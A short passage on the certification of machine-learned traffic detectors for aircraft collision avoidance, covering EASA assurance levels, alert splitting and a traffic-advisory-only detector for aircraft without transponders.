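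Designers could divide an alert along this line and seek approval for each part on different evidence. EASA doesn't allow a learned component a lower assurance level merely for being a small part of a larger system, so dividing the alert wouldn't lower the standard for the detector. If a missed detection would prevent an RA, the detector would presumably need Level B, which the first issue of the joint standard excludes.

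A detector that only adds traffic advisories might be an easier first case for regulators. It could alert pilots to aircraft without working transponders, against which TCAS II gives no protection. A miss would leave the pilots no worse off than today, unless they had come to rely on the detector and looked out of the window less. False detections would still cause unnecessary alerts, and the developers would have to show that pilots could tolerate them.
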